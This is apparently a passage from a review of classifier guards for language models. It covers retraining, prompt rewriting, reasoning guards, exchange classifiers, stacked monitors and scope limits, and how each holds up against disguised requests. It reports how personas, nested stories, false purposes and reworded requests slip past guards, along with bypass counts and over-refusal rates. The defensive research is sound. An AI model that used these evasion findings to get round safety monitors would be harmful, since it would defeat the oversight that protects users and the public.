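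The developers' experience with other languages supports Karne's rule. In an early version, they translated only harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They then translated harmless prompts too. This reduced the problem, but the smaller HaloGuard still flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones, even though about 70% of its training prompts in those languages were harmless. Putting a style under both labels is not enough by itself. The developers think these languages had too little training data near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

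### Equal scores for paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give paraphrases the same score, without telling them which score was right. Their method works on the model's answers rather than users' prompts. The guard first scores an answer's paraphrases, and a rule combines the scores into a target p̂. Training then minimises the average distance from that target:

loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

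Here pᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase i, and n is the number of paraphrases. The method needs no human labels, but its results depend heavily on how the target is chosen.

Using the mean score of an answer's paraphrases as the training target pushed scores towards "safe". Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, where anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The mean is 0.55, so training would teach the guard to call all five safe, although it was right about the first three. With this target, accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people labelled for safety, fell by 0.7 points on average for the larger guards and 1.3 for the smaller ones.

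Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target based on how the scores were distributed. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.30 in the example. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the median, for instance at the 40th percentile.

They trained the six guards they had tested on paraphrases. Before training, 28% to 51% of answers had at least one paraphrase that received a different verdict, averaged over answers the guard rated unsafe, uncertain and safe. Training reduced this to 7% to 25%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth.

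A guard can be consistent but inaccurate. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest rate of changed verdicts, at 7%, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was 49%. Training can also make a guard ignore differences in meaning that matter. It lowered Llama Guard 3's score for the instruction to prevent unauthorised access from 0.90 to 0.44, so the guard treated that instruction as unsafe, like the stricter instruction not to let anyone in. More such cases are likely because the check on meaning is weak.

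Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on four styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, all six guards changed their verdicts less often when answers they had confidently rated unsafe were rewritten in these styles. The share of changed verdicts fell from 20–85% to 17–37% across the guards. But three guards became less consistent on answers they had confidently rated safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share of these verdicts that changed rose from 19% to 27%.

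These styles reword an answer without giving the request a persona or an acceptable purpose. The results are therefore good evidence that training can reduce sensitivity to wording, but weak evidence that it would help against personas or false purposes.

### One case in several formats

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in up to five forms: a prompt, an answer, a conversation, a log of an AI agent's actions, and a log of several agents working together. They then retrained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on these versions.

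Training added two losses to the usual one for wrong verdicts. A contrastive loss pushed the guard's internal representations of the same case in different formats closer together, and away from those of other cases. The other loss penalised the guard when its confidence on one version of a case did not match how reliably it judged the other versions.

The three main tests differed in format from the training data. ATBench contains agent logs with a different layout, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench include a written policy that the guard must apply. The table shows F1 scores.

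| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10% | 4% | 57% |
| Retrained, usual loss only | 47% | 55% | 66% |
| Retrained, full method | 66% | 65% | 75% |

Most of the gain came from the new training data. Training on it with the usual loss alone raised average F1 from 24% to 56%, and the full method raised it to 69%. On ordinary prompt and answer benchmarks, F1 stayed within about one point of the original model's.

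Pham and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, which makes the new scores hard to interpret. If half the cases in a test were unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. The full method's scores on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are close to that, although the actual mix of cases may differ.

These tests use formats absent from training, though ATBench differs mainly in layout, since the training formats included agent logs. None of them covers formats a user might choose to frame a request, such as an office form or a film script. The method could be extended to such formats by adding harmful and harmless versions of each to the training data, but the results don't show how well that would work.

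### Predicting the goal and framing separately

A guard could also try to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to do this using a protected model's internal state. Its 6,269 prompts combine goals and framings in a controlled way, with many pairs that share only a goal and others that share only a framing. The network learned one representation for the goal and another for the framing by bringing matching pairs closer together in each.

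The separation was only partial. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal representation, and the framing for 18%. The framing representation still contained a lot of information about the goal, which accounted for 18% of its variation, compared with 22% for the framing.

The detector built on this network uses only the framing representation. It learns what framing looks like in about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing is more unusual than a 95th-percentile threshold. One version selects the model layer where harmful and harmless framings differ most. Across eight protected models, its accuracy was 74% to 94%, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector, JBShield.

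It therefore detects unusual framing rather than harmful goals. It could flag a harmless request in an elaborate story, and it is unlikely to flag a plainly stated harmful request. The threshold would also flag about 5% of harmless prompts similar to those used to set it, five times the rate Karne allowed.

Farzam and colleagues argue that the detector should work on new goals because it relies on framing. That reliance makes unfamiliar framings the more important test, but their main results don't clearly include one. They tested the detector on the collection they had built and on the jailbreak prompts they had used to build it. A new but innocent framing might also look as unusual as a harmful one.

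GLiGuard also makes separate predictions about harm categories and jailbreak strategies, and Zaratiana and colleagues use fixed rules to combine its predictions into a verdict. They generated the training labels for these two tasks automatically, so they call the tasks weakly supervised. Their main benchmarks score only the verdict on harm, so they don't show how accurately GLiGuard identifies a jailbreak strategy.

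*Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's October 2026 SecWest talk, describes a classifier that predicts harm, goal and framing. Automated agents keep generating new attacks with several layers of framing, and the developers retrain the classifier on the harmful prompts it misses and the legitimate ones it blocks. They release a new version only if recall holds up and false positives stay within a set limit. This process could test unfamiliar framings more directly than a fixed benchmark would, but the abstract gives no error rates.

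## Defences outside the guard's training

Retraining helps mainly with framings that developers thought to include, and many operators can't retrain their guard. They can still change the text that the guard judges, have it reason before it gives a verdict, or base the decision partly on other evidence.

### Rewriting the prompt before scoring it

If a wrapper hides what a request is for, a system can try to remove the wrapper before judging the request. *SRD-Guard* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites each prompt in five more direct ways. Four small general-purpose models then rate the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four ratings for each text.

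The system blocks the prompt if any of the six texts scores 6 or more, and passes it unchanged if all six score below 3. For prompts in between, it compares the original's score with the rewrites' average. If the average is higher, the protected model receives the riskiest rewrite with a safety warning. Otherwise, the model receives the original prompt with a warning.

Suppose someone asks for a forged doctor's note as a prop for a comedy. The prompt scores 2.5 and its rewrites score 4.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.5, for an average of 4.8. No text reaches 6, so the system doesn't block the request, but it sends the model the 5.5 version, which asks for the note more openly. This uses a pattern from Karne's experiments, where the model refused far more often when the wording was blunt.

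Wang and colleagues tested 300 harmful requests in three kinds of disguise, one of them nested stories. With a version of Llama 3 that had little safety training, 91% of the disguised requests failed to get a harmful answer, compared with 51% when the system ran without rewriting. For nested stories, the rate fell from 98% to 47% without rewriting. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has its own safety training, it fell from 100% to 65%. DeepSeek alone resisted 48% to 85% of the requests, depending on the disguise, so much of the system's added protection came from the rewrites.

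The system refused 8% of sensitive but harmless prompts with Llama and 12% with DeepSeek, about 2 percentage points more than the models refused on their own. But those prompts came from OR-Bench and did not use the three disguises, so they are not matched controls and don't show how the system handles a harmless nested story.

Rewriting a request also leaves open how to treat context that is true. If a personnel manager who really trains staff to spot forgeries asks for a sample, the rewriting model must keep that purpose, or the request becomes one for a forged note. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to keep essential context, but acknowledge that no clear line separates a genuine purpose from a disguise.

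The results also depend heavily on the set-up. With four rating models, the system stopped 85% of encoded requests and wrongly refused 8% of harmless prompts. A fifth rating model changed those figures to 66% and 32%. Going from one rewrite to five lowered wrong refusals from 24% to 8%, even though each extra rewrite gives the system another chance to reach the blocking score. The chosen settings were the best on one of the attacks in the main test, so the headline results may somewhat overstate the system's performance.

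An ordinary guard judges a prompt once, while SRD-Guard has to wait for the rewrites and then collect 24 ratings, because four models each rate six texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can take substantially more hardware than a single classifier.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard that writes an analysis before its verdict might notice when a story or job title disguises a harmful request. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to do this, using analyses written by GPT-4o-mini. The training set had 1,000 labelled prompts, each with a short analysis that named any disguise and explained the label.

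On the disguised prompts in WildGuard's test set, recall rose from 51% to 92%. To find out how much of the gain came from the reasoning, Lin and colleagues also trained a version on the same 1,000 prompts with the verdicts but not the reasoning. The test set also includes harmless prompts in similar disguises, and Lin and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply the false-positive rates below.

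| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall, disguised prompts | Disguised harmless prompts flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 7% | 0.44 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 85% | 17% | 0.68 |
| Trained on analyses and verdicts | 92% | 28% | 0.64 |

Most of the gain in recall came from ordinary training. Adding the analyses raised recall by a further 8 points and false positives by 11, so the guard became slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Asking the original guard to reason, without further training, didn't help.

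Lin and colleagues argue that reasoning did more than lower the guard's threshold for flagging prompts, because the guard flagged more disguised prompts but fewer plain ones. That pattern also fits a guard that has learned to treat a disguise as a sign of harm. The analyses helped the guard catch 27 disguised harmful prompts that both the original and the verdict-only version missed, all of which used role-play, fictional worlds or professional personas. But it also wrongly flagged 109 harmless prompts that the original had passed, including a request for an "editor" to review a controversial article. When the guard missed a harmful prompt, it had usually accepted the stated educational purpose in its analysis.

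These results come from a single training run, and half of the training prompts came from the same project as the test set. The analysis adds 50 to 100 tokens per prompt. Llama Guard normally generates only a few, so the analysis could account for most of the waiting time on short prompts, though Lin and colleagues call the added tokens negligible.

Other recent work questions whether the written reasoning affects the verdict much. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), researchers had a guard generate its reasoning five times for each input. Only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, and longer reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct verdict. The stable verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, since five sound analyses of the same prompt should also agree. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which adding reasoning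 to a fixed base model did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. At a strict false-positive limit, a small encoder that outputs only labels also kept far more recall than the reasoning guard, whose scores clustered at the extremes.

To avoid the delay of writing out its reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reasons internally and writes an explanation only on request. It takes about 25 milliseconds per input in batches of 50, though its developers warn that differences in hardware and batch size make comparisons with other guards unreliable.

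### Judging the answer together with the prompt

A persona or a false purpose can make a harmful request look innocent, but the protected model's answer must still contain the instructions, code or forged note to be useful. A guard that checks the answer therefore has evidence that the prompt doesn't provide.

The answer alone can be just as misleading. Nothing in a doctor's note shows that the doctor never saw the patient, and the prompt may look like a half-completed office form. Only someone who reads both can see that the model has invented an examination to fill in the form. A user can also tell the model to use innocent names for dangerous things, so the answer looks harmless without the prompt.

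Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then rereads it together with the answer as the model writes. They paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of serious bypasses. A serious bypass is a single strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

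| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious bypasses per attempt as the separate classifiers. But it had two in 226,000 attempts, and the old rate would have produced only about four, so the difference could be luck. The new system also used a larger model to check answers and protected a different Claude model. There is a convincing explanation for why joint reading should help, but this comparison is weak evidence for how much it helps.

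Checking every answer with a larger classifier raised computing costs by 50%. The two-stage version reduced this cost by running a classifier about a third the size on all traffic and sending only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Newer models and other engineering improvements accounted for much of the saving. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can have a high false-positive rate without annoying users.

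In the final version, a probe on Claude's internal state does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Testers in the bounty programme found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. Expert testers outside the programme did find such strategies against the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

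The refusal rate of 0.05% is measured across Claude's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or dangerous chemicals. The rate among chemists and biologists could be much higher, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. They don't report separate results for personas or false purposes.

### Combining guards

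Two guards are better than one only if they miss different requests. Suppose each misses 40% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same requests, the second guard adds nothing and the figure stays at 40%. In general,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%.

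Extra false alarms are a disadvantage of using two guards instead of one. If a system blocks a prompt when either guard flags it, two guards with 1% false-positive rates can wrongly block up to 2% of harmless prompts. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator has to make both guards flag fewer prompts, so each misses more harmful requests.

Karne measured both effects on the 344 requests that softer wording had unlocked. The seven monitors were the four guards, two probes and another detector that reads the protected model's internal state. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. With each monitor at its own 1% limit, the best pair let through 108 requests, while the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153. But that pair wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard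 alone let through 116 requests when set to the same rate.

Karne tested combinations of monitors while holding the combined false-positive rate to 1%. Flagging a request whenever either of two monitors flagged it never beat using gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Combining all seven monitors this way did worse, letting through 184 harmful requests. If their false alarms never overlapped, each monitor could flag only about 0.14% of harmless prompts to stay within the 1% limit, and at such strict thresholds they miss many more harmful requests. Averaging two monitors' scores beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone for only one pair, which let through 133.

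Averaging worked better for Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe and external classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. The scores of these two monitors were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well. Karne's probes also used the protected model's internal state, but that state showed weaker signs of harm when the wording was indirect. Adding a different kind of monitor therefore helps little if the same feature of a prompt misleads both monitors.

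Combining a model with a keyword filter may work better than combining two models, according to Yang (2026) in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang tested guards on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A filter with 174 text patterns missed 13.4%, but the filter and one of the models together missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected from independent errors.

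A guard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added when combined with other guards. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the filter's misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed.

Yang's result may not carry over to framed prompts, because a dangerous action usually contains a recognisable command, while an indirect request may contain none of the words the filter looks for. Yang also did not test the filter against attackers who adapt to it. Even without such attackers, it missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection it had not been designed for.

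*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older 7-billion-parameter model, against attackers who know the defences. The automated attacks adapted to each safeguard and then to the whole system. The safeguards included an 8-billion-parameter guard, two probes and two simple text filters. The guard alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together reduced it to 2%, but the difference between 3% and 2% was too small to distinguish from chance.

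Without the guard, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% estimated from their separate results. The strongest let through 65% by itself. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member. Several of these safeguards stopped almost nothing alone, so the results partly show that adding an ineffective layer doesn't help.

With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the guard alone and 8% for Vicuna without safeguards. Some of these refusals came from interactions between safeguards, since the full system refused 23 prompts that the model did not refuse with any single safeguard.

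The 3% attack success rate against the guard also depended on the attack method. When a language model reworded the requests instead of adding framing sentences from a fixed list, 19% of attacks succeeded, even though this method tried about one thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the guard classifying the added sentences as a jailbreak but the reworded requests as harmless.

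### Permission from outside the conversation

None of these defences can check who a user is or whether a claim to have permission is true. An operator can get this information elsewhere instead of relying on the user's claims. For example, a hospital could verify its doctors when they log in and pass their status to the guard in a field that users can't edit. The guard would then treat "I am a doctor" in a prompt as no evidence either way.

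A simpler option is to limit the AI to the same set of tasks for every user. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber does this for its AI agents. Here "persona" means the agent's permitted function, not a role that the user claims. Developers list the requests that each agent should handle, and a guard checks every message and answer against the list. For example, if a banking assistant's list doesn't include giving out other customers' details, the assistant doesn't need to decide whether someone asking for them is really an auditor.

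Pal and colleagues tested this on messages for banking, travel, office work and workplace chat agents. They compared ways of describing the agent's purpose to the same guard.

| Instructions to the guard | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 93% | 57% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted functions | 97% | 83% | 3.7% |
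| Same list, revised after errors | 97% | 94% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden functions | 87% | 15% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99% | 97% | 8.2% |

The list of permitted functions worked much better than the list of forbidden ones, because developers can more easily describe what an agent is for than everything it shouldn't do. Adding the forbidden list to the revised permitted list caught slightly more unwanted messages, but more than doubled the number of legitimate messages blocked. The guard also blocked 92% of messages that combined a permitted request with an attack or an out-of-scope request.

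The 97% covers six types of attack together, including impersonating an authority, so it doesn't measure resistance to false personas specifically. The benchmark's labels also come from the same lists that the guard enforces. Real users will send legitimate requests that the developers forgot to list, and the guard may block them. Uber therefore runs new lists on real traffic without blocking anything at first, and people review the changes.

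The guard uses a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. Smaller models were less suitable because they wrongly rejected more legitimate requests. On one agent's legitimate requests, a 3-billion-parameter model rejected 33% to 51%, an 8-billion-parameter model rejected 7% to 15%, and the chosen model rejected at most 1%. However, the chosen model let through 15% of attacks, compared with 7% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

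In load tests, half of the guard's checks took at most about 25 milliseconds and 90% took at most 61, excluding network delays. Each exchange needs two checks, one before the agent acts and one before the user sees the answer. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guard wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%.

Limiting an assistant to permitted functions gives less protection when those functions are broad. An assistant for writing any kind of document could reasonably list letters and forms among its functions, so a forged doctor's note might fall within its scope. A general-purpose chatbot can exclude hardly any functions. Such products would have to rely more on verified accounts, which Pal and colleagues did not test. Verification takes time, requires users to give up some privacy, and can't stop someone from misusing a genuine account.
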